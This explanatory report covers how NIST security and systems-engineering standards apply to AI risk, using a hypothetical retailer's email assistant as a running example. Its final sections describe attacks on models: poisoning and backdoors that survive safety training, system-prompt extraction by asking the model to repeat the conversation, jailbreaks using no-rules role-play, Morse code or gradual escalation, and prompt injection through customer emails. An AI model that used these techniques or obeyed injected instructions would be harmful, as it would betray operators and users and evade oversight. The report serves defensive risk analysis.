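# Systems Engineering and Security Standards for Managing AI Risk

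## What AI risk managers borrow from security engineering

Systems engineering is the branch of engineering concerned with designing, building, running and retiring systems of many parts so that the parts together do the job. It developed through work on aircraft, spacecraft, telephone networks and power plants, where no single specialist understands everything and a fault in one place can cause damage in another. Security engineers adopted much of the method for computer systems, and people who manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow from them. In the United States, AI risk managers often start with the publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance.

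NIST wrote most of its security guidance for conventional computer systems, whose makers can state in advance what each part should do. Nobody can state that in full for a language model, which learns from a vast collection of text, so only some of the borrowed methods work for it.

### Systems and emergent properties

NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-160, volume 1, *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning that the parts alone do not. These parts can be hardware, software, data, people, procedures, buildings and even naturally occurring things. A payroll system, for example, includes the clerk who types in the hours and the rule that a second clerk checks them.

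Engineers call a property emergent when it comes from how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. A car's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, but its ability to hold the road in a fast bend depends on how tyres, suspension, driver and road surface work together. Safety and security are also emergent. John A. Thomas made this argument in 2013, when he was president of the International Council on Systems Engineering, in a passage that Ross and colleagues reprint. He wrote that everyone recognises high-speed cornering as something to design for at the level of the whole car, yet systems engineers had been handing "safe" and "private" to specialists, who built safe and private parts. Safe parts help, but the system is safe only if the parts also interact safely.

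A hypothetical retailer, the example from here on, shows how this can go wrong. The retailer pays to use an outside developer's generative model and has built an email assistant on it. The assistant reads 10,000 customer emails a day, looks up the orders they mention, replies, and issues refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval.

A system can fail even when each of its parts works. Suppose the order lookup returns the right record, the refund function rejects any payment above $200, and the model writes replies that fit the record. A customer with a faulty $600 dishwasher writes four times, about the door, the pump, the hose and the late delivery. Each complaint is fair, and the assistant refunds $150 each time. The customer gets the whole $600 back without any employee looking at the case, although the retailer set the limit so that an employee would review large refunds. Testing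 the parts one at a time would not have revealed the problem. The retailer's maximum daily loss also depends on a combination, in this case the refund limit and the number of emails. In the worst case, which is unlikely, all 10,000 emails in a day would end in a $200 refund, and the retailer would pay out $2 million before anyone approved anything.

The idea is much older than AI assistants. Ross and colleagues open with a line from the Ware Report, which a US Defense Science Board task force produced in 1970. The task force called computer security a system design problem and warned that a secure system needed physical, personnel and administrative safeguards as well as software ones. When NIST announced the current edition of SP 800-160, it described security as an emergent property and compared the work to the engineering that makes aircraft and bridges safe.

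### A definition of security modelled on safety

Ross and colleagues define security as freedom from "the conditions that can cause a loss of assets" with unacceptable consequences. An asset is anything of value to a stakeholder, including people, data, reputation and equipment, and stakeholders decide which consequences are unacceptable. Ross and colleagues call these conditions adversity, and they include determined attackers, human error, component faults, misuse and natural disasters.

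Ross and colleagues deliberately define security without mentioning an attacker, which may surprise readers who think of computer security as keeping intruders out. In a footnote, they say they chose their wording to align with a prevailing definition of safety, and they cite the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson's observation that once everything is connected, you can't have safety without security. The closest match to their wording in common use is probably the definition in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, where safety means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage to property and the like. Ross and colleagues say they also adapted their concept of an "adequately secure" system from "adequately safe".

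This wording is the main reason the security method can be applied to AI at all. Say the retailer's assistant puts one customer's home address into a reply to another, though no one broke in or tricked the model. A narrow view of security would leave this to another department as a quality problem. Under SP 800-160 it is a loss of an asset (the customer's data), so the security engineers have to deal with it. Ross and colleagues also advise engineers to focus on the effect they want to control rather than its cause, since nobody can know every form of adversity in advance. That advice suits generative models rather well. The retailer may never learn why the model used the wrong address, but it can still check outgoing emails for addresses that don't belong to the recipient.

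One difficulty with the broad definition of "security" is that people at NIST and around it also use the word in a narrower sense. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* observes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unintended actions. Under the SP 800-160 definition, such a system wouldn't be secure if its stakeholders had declared that harm unacceptable. Neither usage is wrong, so a buyer has to ask which one a vendor means when it calls an AI product secure.

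The other difficulty is scope, because Ross and colleagues leave it to the stakeholders to name the assets and consequences that count. They do include assets that stakeholders must protect but don't own, so the retailer can't leave out its customers' data just because the customers own it. But the analysis still omits any harm that no stakeholder thought to name, even if the engineers do everything else well.

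### How a generative model differs from specified software

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, and testers can compare what the program does with its specification. Developers train a generative model on large data sets to produce text, images, code or actions in response to an input. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the output resembles the examples or scores well on some measure. Nobody writes a rule for answering an email about a late parcel, so the developers find out how the model answers largely by trying it. The same email can also get a different reply on a second run, because the software usually computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and draws one at random. Testers have no complete specification to test against, because no one could list the right reply to every email a customer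 might send. NIST, in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), adds that training data can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, with effects on the system that are hard to understand. The retailer's assistant may also behave differently after the developer releases a new version of the bought-in model, even if the retailer hasn't changed its own code.

SP 800-160 relies heavily on requirements. For Ross and colleagues, a trustworthy system must demonstrably meet its requirements, and the requirements themselves must be complete, consistent and correct. They quote the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who holds that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that the requirements are sufficiently complete and well defined, and that someone can evaluate them accurately.

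The retailer can meet Neumann's standard for well-defined requirements in part of its system. "Never pay more than $200 on one order without approval" is a complete requirement. A programmer can enforce it in ordinary code outside the model, and a tester can check it. It would also have caught the dishwasher case. "Reply helpfully and truthfully" is also a requirement, but it is far from well defined in Neumann's sense. So the borrowed method applies almost fully to everything around the model, but much less to the model itself.

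This difference can be overstated, because systems engineers have always worked with people, who also have no complete specification. A human clerk who answers customer email learned the job by example, gives different answers on different days, and came with no list of correct replies. SP 800-160 still counts that clerk as a system element, and organisations cope through training, spending limits and supervision. This is why so many sensible safeguards for AI systems resemble those for new employees. The similarity is limited, however, because one model can make the same mistake across all 10,000 emails in a day, whereas fifty clerks would make somewhat different mistakes. A clerk can also usually say when a case looks odd, but the retailer would have to test whether a model does so reliably.

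### The NIST publications and what each is for

NIST set out its security method across a series of Special Publications, written at different times and mainly for US federal agencies. Six of them matter most for managing AI risk.

| Publication | Task | What people do with it | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-39 (2011) | Manage risk across the organisation | Leaders frame risk (set assumptions and tolerances), then assess it, respond to it and monitor it | The board decides how much it can bear to lose in wrong refunds |
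| SP 800-30 (revised 2012) | Assess | Analysts list what could go wrong and rate likelihood and impact on set scales | An analyst rates the chance that customers invent complaints to get refunds |
| SP 800-37 (revised 2018) | Authorise | A senior official decides whether the system may operate, given the risk that remains | A named director signs before launch, or refuses to |
| SP 800-53 (revised 2020) | Choose controls | Staff select security controls, meaning technical or organisational safeguards, from a catalogue | Staff pick access limits and logging for the order database |
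| SP 800-160, vol. 1 (revised 2022) | Engineer | Engineers build protection into the design, from first concept to retirement | Engineers put the refund limit outside the model |
| SP 800-61 (revised 2025) | Respond | Teams prepare for incidents, detect them, contain them and recover | A team switches off refunds when payments jump |

SP 800-39 sets out the overall risk management cycle, and the other documents mostly fill in parts of it. SP 800-30 expands the "assess" step. SP 800-37 covers a single system from planning through to a signed decision and the monitoring that follows, using the SP 800-53 catalogue. SP 800-160 differs somewhat because it is written for the engineers who design the system. In October 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft revision of SP 800-100, its security handbook for executives, with an overview of how NIST's main frameworks relate. It is taking comments until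 4 December.

The current SP 800-160 came out on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and four of the other five documents are older. Only SP 800-61 has had a full revision since. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, lists another update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work, following a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants.

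### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST also released a document specifically about AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), on 26 January 2023. The name can be confusing because SP 800-37 is also called the Risk Management Framework, and security staff tend to call it "the RMF".

The core of the AI RMF consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and NIST applies it to every stage of an organisation's risk management. The other three apply to particular systems at particular stages. Mapping means establishing what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means ranking them and acting on them. At the retailer, governing would include naming the person who is accountable for the assistant, and mapping would include noticing that some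 of the people who write in are elderly, angry or writing in a second language. On 26 July 2024 NIST added a companion, the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to generative models. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, across twelve categories of risk.

Unlike the Special Publications in the table, the AI RMF describes outcomes that an organisation should reach and leaves the method largely open. An analyst who follows SP 800-30 fills in a table of ratings, and staff who follow SP 800-53 produce a list of security controls, but the AI RMF contains no rating tables or catalogue of controls. It also covers more than security. NIST names seven groups of characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient" and others such as safe, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair.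 The AI RMF counts harms to groups, communities, society and the environment, which helps to include people whom a company's own list of stakeholders would miss.

The AI RMF and NIST's security publications also differ in legal force. The AI RMF is voluntary for everyone, but federal purchasing rules require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes. The article adds that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade, so voluntary publications may not stay voluntary. Federal policy also requires agencies to apply SP 800-160's principles to their high-value assets, though private companies can choose whether to use them.

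The retailer can use the AI RMF to decide which questions to ask about its assistant, and the Special Publications to work through many of the answers. But the older procedures help least with the questions most distinctive to AI, such as how often the model will state something false.

NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but no revised version seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions concern subject matter and would not by themselves change the four functions, though NIST may make other changes. NIST also continues to build on the existing version, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

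### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

Anyone who looks up these documents will find new vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Two provisions in the full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, limit the practical effect. The new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter older regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, so the meaning could still change. For now, the expected effects are procedural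 and administrative rather than substantive, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

The statutory definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, so the federal document counts even the retailer's email assistant as super intelligence. This is odd for readers who know the word from philosophy or AI research, where a superintelligence is a system that far surpasses human beings in nearly every field.

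NIST adopted the new term soon after the order. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a landing page created nine years before the order, now has the new title and a modification date of 30 September 2026. A draft on attacks against machine learning, released in November (NIST, 2026), uses "Agentic SI Systems" throughout and is numbered in a new series, SP 2400. The AI RMF still has its old name, so a search for NIST's guidance now has to include both terms. This report uses "AI" except in titles.

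## Deciding what the system is and which losses count

Somebody has to decide what the system includes and which outcomes are unacceptable before anyone can rate a risk or choose a safeguard. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct later, because an analyst won't find harms in a part of the system that was left off the diagram. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby phrase the first question as "What is the system?", and there are at least three reasonable answers for the retailer's email assistant.

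### Three boundaries for one assistant

The retailer could draw the system boundary around only the model it bought. It could add the software it built around the model to look up orders, pay refunds and send email. Or it could include all of that plus the employees who approve refunds above $200, the customers, and the developer that supplies the model.

| Boundary | Harms an analyst would find | Harms an analyst would miss |
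|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Insulting or false text; personal details that the model memorised in training | Wrong refunds and leaked orders, since the model by itself can't pay anyone and holds no order records |
| The assistant with its tools | One customer's order details in another's reply; several small refunds on one order | Employees who approve large refunds without reading them; customers who act on a false answer |
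| The assistant with staff, customers and developer | The harms above, and those that come from people's habits or from a change at the developer | Harms that fall on society at large |

Suppose a customer asks whether a tablet's guarantee covers a cracked screen, and the assistant replies that it does, for three years. The guarantee actually lasts one year and excludes cracks. Someone who tests only the model can't tell that the reply is false, because the guarantee isn't part of the model. With the second boundary, a tester can compare the reply with the retailer's written policy and find the error. Only the third boundary includes the harm to the customer, who buys the tablet because of the reply. Fourteen months later, an employee who has never seen the email rejects the claim.

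Systems that the retailer leaves outside the boundary can still harm the retailer. Ross and colleagues call the system under analysis the system of interest, and anything that exchanges data or other resources with it an interfacing system. Some interfacing systems are enabling systems, which help create or sustain the system of interest, such as the computers on which the developer trains the model. Others are interoperating systems, which share a task with it, such as the bank that moves the refund money. A fairly narrow boundary is defensible if the engineers list these outside systems and write down what they assume about each. For example, they may assume that the developer will warn the retailer before changing the model, and the retailer ought to check whether the contract supports that assumption.

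The widest boundary is right for naming losses because it leaves out the least, but it is poor for testing because the retailer can't specify how its customers behave or inspect its supplier. Most of the requirements the retailer can enforce apply to the assistant with its tools.

The boundary also needs a date, because the system can change after it is analysed. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a submission from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) point out that conventional engineers work from a model of the system, a description they can analyse. In an AI system, they write, both the structure and the state keep changing, and at different speeds. The assistant's state changes with every email and order, while its structure changes when the developer releases a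 new version or the retailer connects another tool. After a structural change, an earlier analysis may no longer describe the running system.

### From an asset to a requirement

SP 800-160 starts with assets, meaning things of value, and works towards requirements that a tester can check. Ross and colleagues sort assets into classes such as people, data, intellectual property, equipment and the system's own capability. Reputation and trust form a separate class, which an organisation protects by protecting everything else. Stakeholders can name most of the assets they care about, but not all of those the system needs to work. For example, customers and directors are unlikely to mention the access key that the assistant uses to open the order database, so the engineers have to add it.

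The next step is to define what losing the asset would mean. Ross and colleagues count failing to keep an asset in the state its owner wants as a loss, so data can be lost while the owner still has every copy. They also ask for a time frame, because an asset's life may differ from the system's. The retailer's order records existed before the assistant and will outlast it. An address that the assistant sends to a stranger stays in the stranger's inbox after the retailer switches the assistant off.

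Engineers then judge how bad the consequences would be. Ross and colleagues again want them to focus on the effect rather than its cause, and at this stage to set likelihood aside as well. In their example, a flat tyre strands the driver of a parked car until someone changes the wheel, whether a nail or a knife caused it. This judgement doesn't help engineers decide which losses to worry about most often, so it can't replace a risk assessment. The hazard-finding method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) also starts from a list of losses.

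The stakeholders use the asset, the time frame, the kind of loss and the consequences to decide what needs protection and in what order. They may disagree; for example, a customer hiding from a violent former partner values the protection of her address far more than the marketing department does. Somebody has to resolve such differences before the engineers can proceed. The engineers then turn each protection need into a requirement and attach a method for verifying it.

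### Three losses and a requirement for each

The retailer might end up with three losses at the top of its list. The figures in the table are invented, like the retailer.

| Loss | Protection need | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records disclosed | Personal details reach only the customer they belong to | No reply contains a postal address, telephone number or order number unless it is the retailer's own or appears in the recipient's record | Testers send 5,000 emails that ask about other people's orders, and a program compares every reply with the database. One stray detail is a failure |
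| Money wrongly paid | A run of mistakes costs no more than the retailer can bear | Refunds without an employee's approval total no more than $10,000 a day | On a test copy, testers request 51 refunds of $200, each on a different order, and confirm that the software refuses the last |
| False promises made to customers | Replies commit the retailer only to what its policy offers | In a random sample of 1,000 replies a week, reviewers find at most one promise that the written policy doesn't support | Two employees read the sample separately, and a manager settles any disagreement |

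The refund requirement limits wrong refunds rather than preventing them, and Ross and colleagues treat limiting losses as a legitimate aim alongside prevention. The daily cap reduces the largest possible daily loss from $2 million to $10,000, but some honest customers will have to wait for an employee on busy days.

Ordinary code can enforce the disclosure requirement by checking each email before it goes out. But the requirement would still allow a reply that told one customer what another had bought, as long as it gave no address or number. Ross and colleagues warn that requirements always have gaps like this, so passing every check is necessary but not sufficient for adequate security.

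No simple program can enforce the third requirement, because recognising a promise takes judgement. As is common with generative models, the retailer has to set a maximum rate of false promises and check a sample of replies against it. Even one false promise in 1,000 replies would mean ten a day if the system answers 10,000 emails a day.

### What the developer and the retailer each know

None of the three requirements covers the model's inner workings. The retailer would struggle to write one that did, because it doesn't know which text the developer trained the model on or what kinds of answer the developer rewarded. The developer may not know that the retailer uses the model to pay refunds, let alone what the guarantee covers. Other companies may be using the same model for tutoring or tax advice.

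Risk management standards generally tell an organisation to start with its product's intended use and then consider foreseeable misuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that this is hard for frontier AI, their term for systems that can do a wide range of tasks, because what such a system can do depends partly on the prompts, tools and other software it is later used with. Some developers publish "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses and limits, but Ziosi and colleagues call the practice uneven and find that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

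Systems engineers knew a version of this problem before generative models existed. Ross and colleagues caution that reusing a component in new surroundings may violate the assumptions under which it was judged trustworthy. Every company that deploys a general-purpose model reuses a component in this way.

So the developer and the retailer can each gather only part of the evidence. The developer can test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, how easily users get round its refusals, and whether a thief could copy it. The retailer can test the assistant on its own emails. The retailer would learn very little about guarantees from a developer's report that the model answers 98% of general-knowledge questions correctly. And 5,000 good replies in the retailer's tests wouldn't rule out odd behaviour that was learned in training and is set off by a rare phrase.

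It seems sensible for whoever controls part of the system to set the requirements for it. The retailer can set them for access to records, refunds, and when an employee takes over from the assistant. The developer decides what the model refuses to do and how to protect it from theft. The contract should cover what passes between the two companies. For example, the retailer might ask for 30 days' notice of a new version and continued use of the old one while it repeats its tests. SP 800-39, NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), calls such links between organisations external risk relationships, and NIST wants organisations to set up ways of sharing risk information with suppliers and customers. A small retailer may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, in which case it should design the assistant as though the model could change overnight and enforce every important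 limit in its own code.

The two companies cannot settle some requirements between themselves, because the people at risk are not party to any contract. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, divide these requirements between developers and governments. They hold developers responsible for estimating the risk of a single catastrophic event and want regulators to specify how much harm society will accept. They also think it fairly likely that the companies deploying the models will still have to show that the models are safe.

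### Risk tolerance

Someone has to decide whether ten false promises a day is acceptable. In SP 800-39, NIST gives such decisions to an organisation's senior leaders, as part of what it calls framing risk. Before anyone assesses a particular system, the leaders write down their assumptions about threats and consequences, their constraints, their priorities, and their risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as the level of risk or degree of uncertainty that an organisation finds acceptable. NIST's glossary adds a second definition, the risk an entity will take on to achieve a desired result, which more clearly describes the retailer's trade-off of accepting some wrong refunds to get 10,000 emails answered.

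An organisation's risk tolerance affects how widely its analysts search for threats, as well as which risks its leaders accept. According to NIST, a more tolerant organisation may consider only threats that its peers have already encountered, while a less tolerant one may add threats that are possible in theory. This matters a good deal for an AI assistant, because similar systems have had little time to encounter threats.

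NIST says there is no correct level of risk tolerance. The level reflects an organisation's culture and its leaders' temperament, and it can differ from one kind of loss to another. Leaders who tolerate too little risk may never get the capability they need, and those who tolerate too much may save money now and fail later. But NIST does expect leaders to state their choice unambiguously. "We have a low appetite for customer harm" wouldn't meet that standard, whereas "$10,000 a day in refunds that no employee has approved" would. Dzombak and colleagues go further, arguing that an organisation without a documented risk appetite statement probably shouldn't be trusted with AI, even if the AI itself is sound.

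Ross and colleagues accept that no system provides absolute security, and the only sure way to prevent every disclosure of records is to take away the assistant's access to them. The board would like to write "none" for disclosed records, but it would be more honest to write that any disclosure stops the assistant until someone has investigated. Ross and colleagues also treat the tolerable level as a minimum and expect a system to be as secure as is reasonably practicable beyond it. This means improving the system until the next improvement would require giving up a disproportionate amount of money, time or performance. If $500 of work would halve the number of false promises, the retailer can't refuse because ten a day is within tolerance.

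The weakness of this approach is that leaders set a tolerance for losses that other people suffer. A customer whose address leaks from a retailer had no say in the board's decision. This is already a problem for a retailer, and it is more serious for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because anyone could be at risk.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless the companies adequately reduced those risks. The European Union and 27 countries also announced plans to work on thresholds. Many developers have since published safety frameworks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's law SB 53 increasingly require such frameworks.

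Raman and colleagues describe three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power behind a model. It is easy to state but is only a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, for instance whether it can give a non-expert expert-level help with a weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on likelihood and severity together. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because estimates of the likelihood of a rare catastrophe are so uncertain, and Raman and colleagues accept capability as an imperfect proxy for risk.

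To set a threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend writing out scenarios that lead from a capability to a harm, then grading the harm on a scale (up to 10 deaths, 11 to 100, and so on). Evaluators compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with non-AI sources such as the internet and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues advise developers to set the threshold well below the point of real danger. For a model that anyone will be able to download, they suggest perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds without counting the model's built-in refusals, since users have found ways around virtually all of them.

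*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) starts from the risk tolerance and works towards the capability. It defines tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, then translates it into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, and a key control indicator tracks the protection. In its fictional example, a developer must reach a specified level of security once its model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This requirement is meant to keep the annual chance of economic damage on a $500 million scale below 1%. Any two of tolerance, capability and protection determine the third. A developer that can't reach the required protection has to stop development until it can.

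Aviation is the usual precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. Both precedents rely on numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also traces thresholds and "red lines" to humanitarian law and arms control, which forbid some acts regardless of the odds. Raman and colleagues lean towards this second tradition when they call intolerable risks absolute and say no benefit can justify them. NIST's idea of tolerance, by contrast, always allows risks to be weighed against benefits.

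In aviation, the regulator set the numerical risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that regulators should do the same for AI through a democratically legitimate process, and Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. In practice, AI companies still set most thresholds, often without stating a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from the capability thresholds.

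### Whether anyone can measure against a threshold

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers have used the language of safety engineering to give "a veneer of safety" to thresholds that are speculative or impossible to verify. It says they have been able to do this because society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI.

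At least part of the charge is well supported. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many company frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI models rather than with what people can do unaided. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can grow indefinitely without crossing a threshold. The paper also finds that thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert, so two evaluators could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

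Even a carefully worded threshold leaves open how to treat uncertainty. Say the retailer's reviewers find one false promise in their 1,000 replies, so the assistant passes. The true rate could still be as high as about 4.7 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 47 false promises a day. Raman and colleagues ask developers to decide whether the average estimate or the upper end of the range has to fall below the threshold. The retailer's requirement should specify which, but currently doesn't.

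Defenders of thresholds reply that waiting for exact measurement would mean having no limits while the models improve. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for error. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes choosing indicators that anyone can measure and asking experts what each score implies. For example, experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points.

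This reply succeeds only in part. Evaluators can check whether a model solved 60% of a set of exercises, so outsiders can hold a company to a promise to stop at that score. But the step from a 60% score to a risk "below 1% a year" depends on expert judgement and, according to a footnote in the framework, remains difficult to make with current methods. A margin of safety helps if the experts are somewhat wrong about the danger, but not if the exercises measure the wrong skill. For now, a developer can credibly say whether its model reached the threshold, but it can't say with much confidence what the yearly risk is.

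## Finding the ways the system can cause harm

The retailer has named the losses it most wants to avoid: disclosed customer records, wrongly paid money and false promises. An analyst now has to work out how the assistant could cause them. Security analysts often start from published lists of attacks and accidents and ask which could happen to the system. Safety engineers can instead start from the system's design and ask how each command within it could cause harm. For the email assistant, the lists are better for finding attacks, while the design-based approach is better for finding unintended harm.

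### Threat sources in SP 800-30

SP 800-30, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), separates a threat source from the threat event it causes. One event can have several possible sources. In NIST's example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. NIST sorts threat sources into four types.

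| Threat source | What it covers | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, companies or states that exploit an organisation's dependence on computers | A customer invents a fault to get a refund |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday duties | An administrator gives the assistant access to staff records as well as orders |
| Structural | Equipment or software that fails through age, exhausted resources or conditions beyond its expected limits | The order database runs out of storage and returns incomplete records |
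| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of infrastructure outside the organisation's control | A power cut stops the developer's computers, and emails go unanswered |

NIST's adversarial type includes insiders, competitors, suppliers and customers as well as hostile states. Including customers is useful for a retailer whose most likely attacker is someone falsely claiming that a product arrived broken. Analysts rate an attacker's capability, intent and targeting. For the other three types, they rate only how much of the organisation's computing the event would affect.

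None of the four types clearly covers false answers, a familiar failure of generative models. For example, the assistant replied that the tablet's guarantee lasts three years, when it lasts one. Nobody attacked the assistant, so the source isn't adversarial. The accidental type covers mistakes by individuals, and the model isn't an individual. The structural type comes closest, but the model was running normally on an ordinary email, well within its expected limits. An analyst can stretch the structural type to include the false reply, and probably should, but nothing in the definition would prompt anyone to look for it.

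### Which threat events transfer to an AI system

NIST also provides catalogues of threat events. The catalogue of attacks has more than 80 entries in eight groups that roughly follow the stages of a campaign by a skilled and patient attacker, from reconnaissance to coordinated strikes on several systems. The catalogue of events without an attacker has 18 entries, half of which are fires, floods, storms and earthquakes.

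Most of these events threaten the retailer's computers as they would any organisation's. Some also apply to the assistant with a small change of wording. For example, NIST describes an outsider who uses email or the telephone to trick individuals in an organisation into revealing sensitive information, and the analyst can replace "individuals" with "the model". "Incorrect privilege settings" covers an administrator giving a user too much access, and here the user can be the assistant. The entries on tampered components from suppliers apply to a model bought from a developer. Others, such as wireless jamming and displays that age has made unreadable, are not particularly relevant to the assistant.

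The analyst then grades each event for relevance. An event is "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it and "expected" if its peers or partners have. It is "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, "predicted" if a trusted source has only predicted it, and "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. Events that don't apply get a separate value. The retailer would grade invented complaints as "confirmed", because its clerks dealt with them for years before it had an assistant. Emails containing hidden instructions to the AI system would be "expected" if another shop has received them. Sabotage of the developer's model might be graded only "possible".

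This scale grades the evidence that an event happens. Analysts score the damage and the likelihood separately. The scale works well for attacks with a long history. For a new kind of system, a low grade may just mean that few people have looked for evidence, and a failure that no one has described gets no grade.

NIST offers the catalogues as starting points for organisations to adapt. It also lets analysts start from assets and impacts rather than threats, and encourages them to link events into scenarios, because some weaknesses are exposed only after an attacker has exploited another. NIST also warns about "threat shifting", in which attackers change their plans to get round a safeguard. For example, a fraudster who learns of the retailer's $200 limit might ask for $190. So a careful analyst following SP 800-30 could find a new kind of failure, but would have to think of it unaided.

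### Attacks on the model itself

The 2012 catalogue has no entries for attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report also known as AI 100-2, covers these attacks and classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The older catalogues still cover attacks on the computers that a model runs on.

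In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, altered images have caused vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs. Vassilev and colleagues place evasion under predictive AI, which covers models that sort or score inputs rather than write. NIST's web summary of the report also lists evasion under generative AI, but the report's own scheme for generative models doesn't include it. The retailer would face evasion if it added a model that scores refund claims for fraud, since a fraudster could reword a claim until its score fell.

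A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or with the model. Developers gather text from so many websites that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after further training by a customer and after additional safety training. The retailer can't inspect the developer's training data, so it would struggle to detect a backdoor. It could also create a smaller version of the problem by training the model on its old emails, since customers wrote many of them.

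Privacy attacks extract information that the model has learned or can access. The target may be a passage from the training data, a record in a connected database, or the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that a few fixed requests, such as asking a model to repeat every sentence of the conversation, recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. If the retailer's system prompt mentions the refund limit or the signs of fraud that staff look for, the retailer should assume that customers can discover them.

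In a misuse attack, a user gets around the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model, perhaps to get help with a crime. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Some attackers ask the model to play a character who has no rules, and others put the request into Morse code or a less common language. Attackers may also start with innocent-looking questions and work gradually towards the forbidden one. They can also develop a prompt on a model whose inner settings are public and then use it on one whose settings are secret, so secrecy gives the developer only limited protection. Misuse matters more to the developer than to the retailer, whose list of losses doesn't include it. But the retailer might want to add it if strangers could use its assistant to write malware at the retailer's expense.

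### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is probably the most worrying attack for the retailer, because its assistant reads text from strangers all day. For each email, the software combines the retailer's instructions, the order record and the customer's message into a single text, which the model then continues. Because the model receives everything as one text, it may follow a sentence in the customer's message that looks like an instruction.

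Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses in such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model offers no equally firm separation. The retailer can put markers around the customer's email and tell the model to treat everything between them as information. That may help, but the markers and the instruction are also text that the model has to interpret. Vassilev and colleagues caution that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice, without proof that they are secure, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

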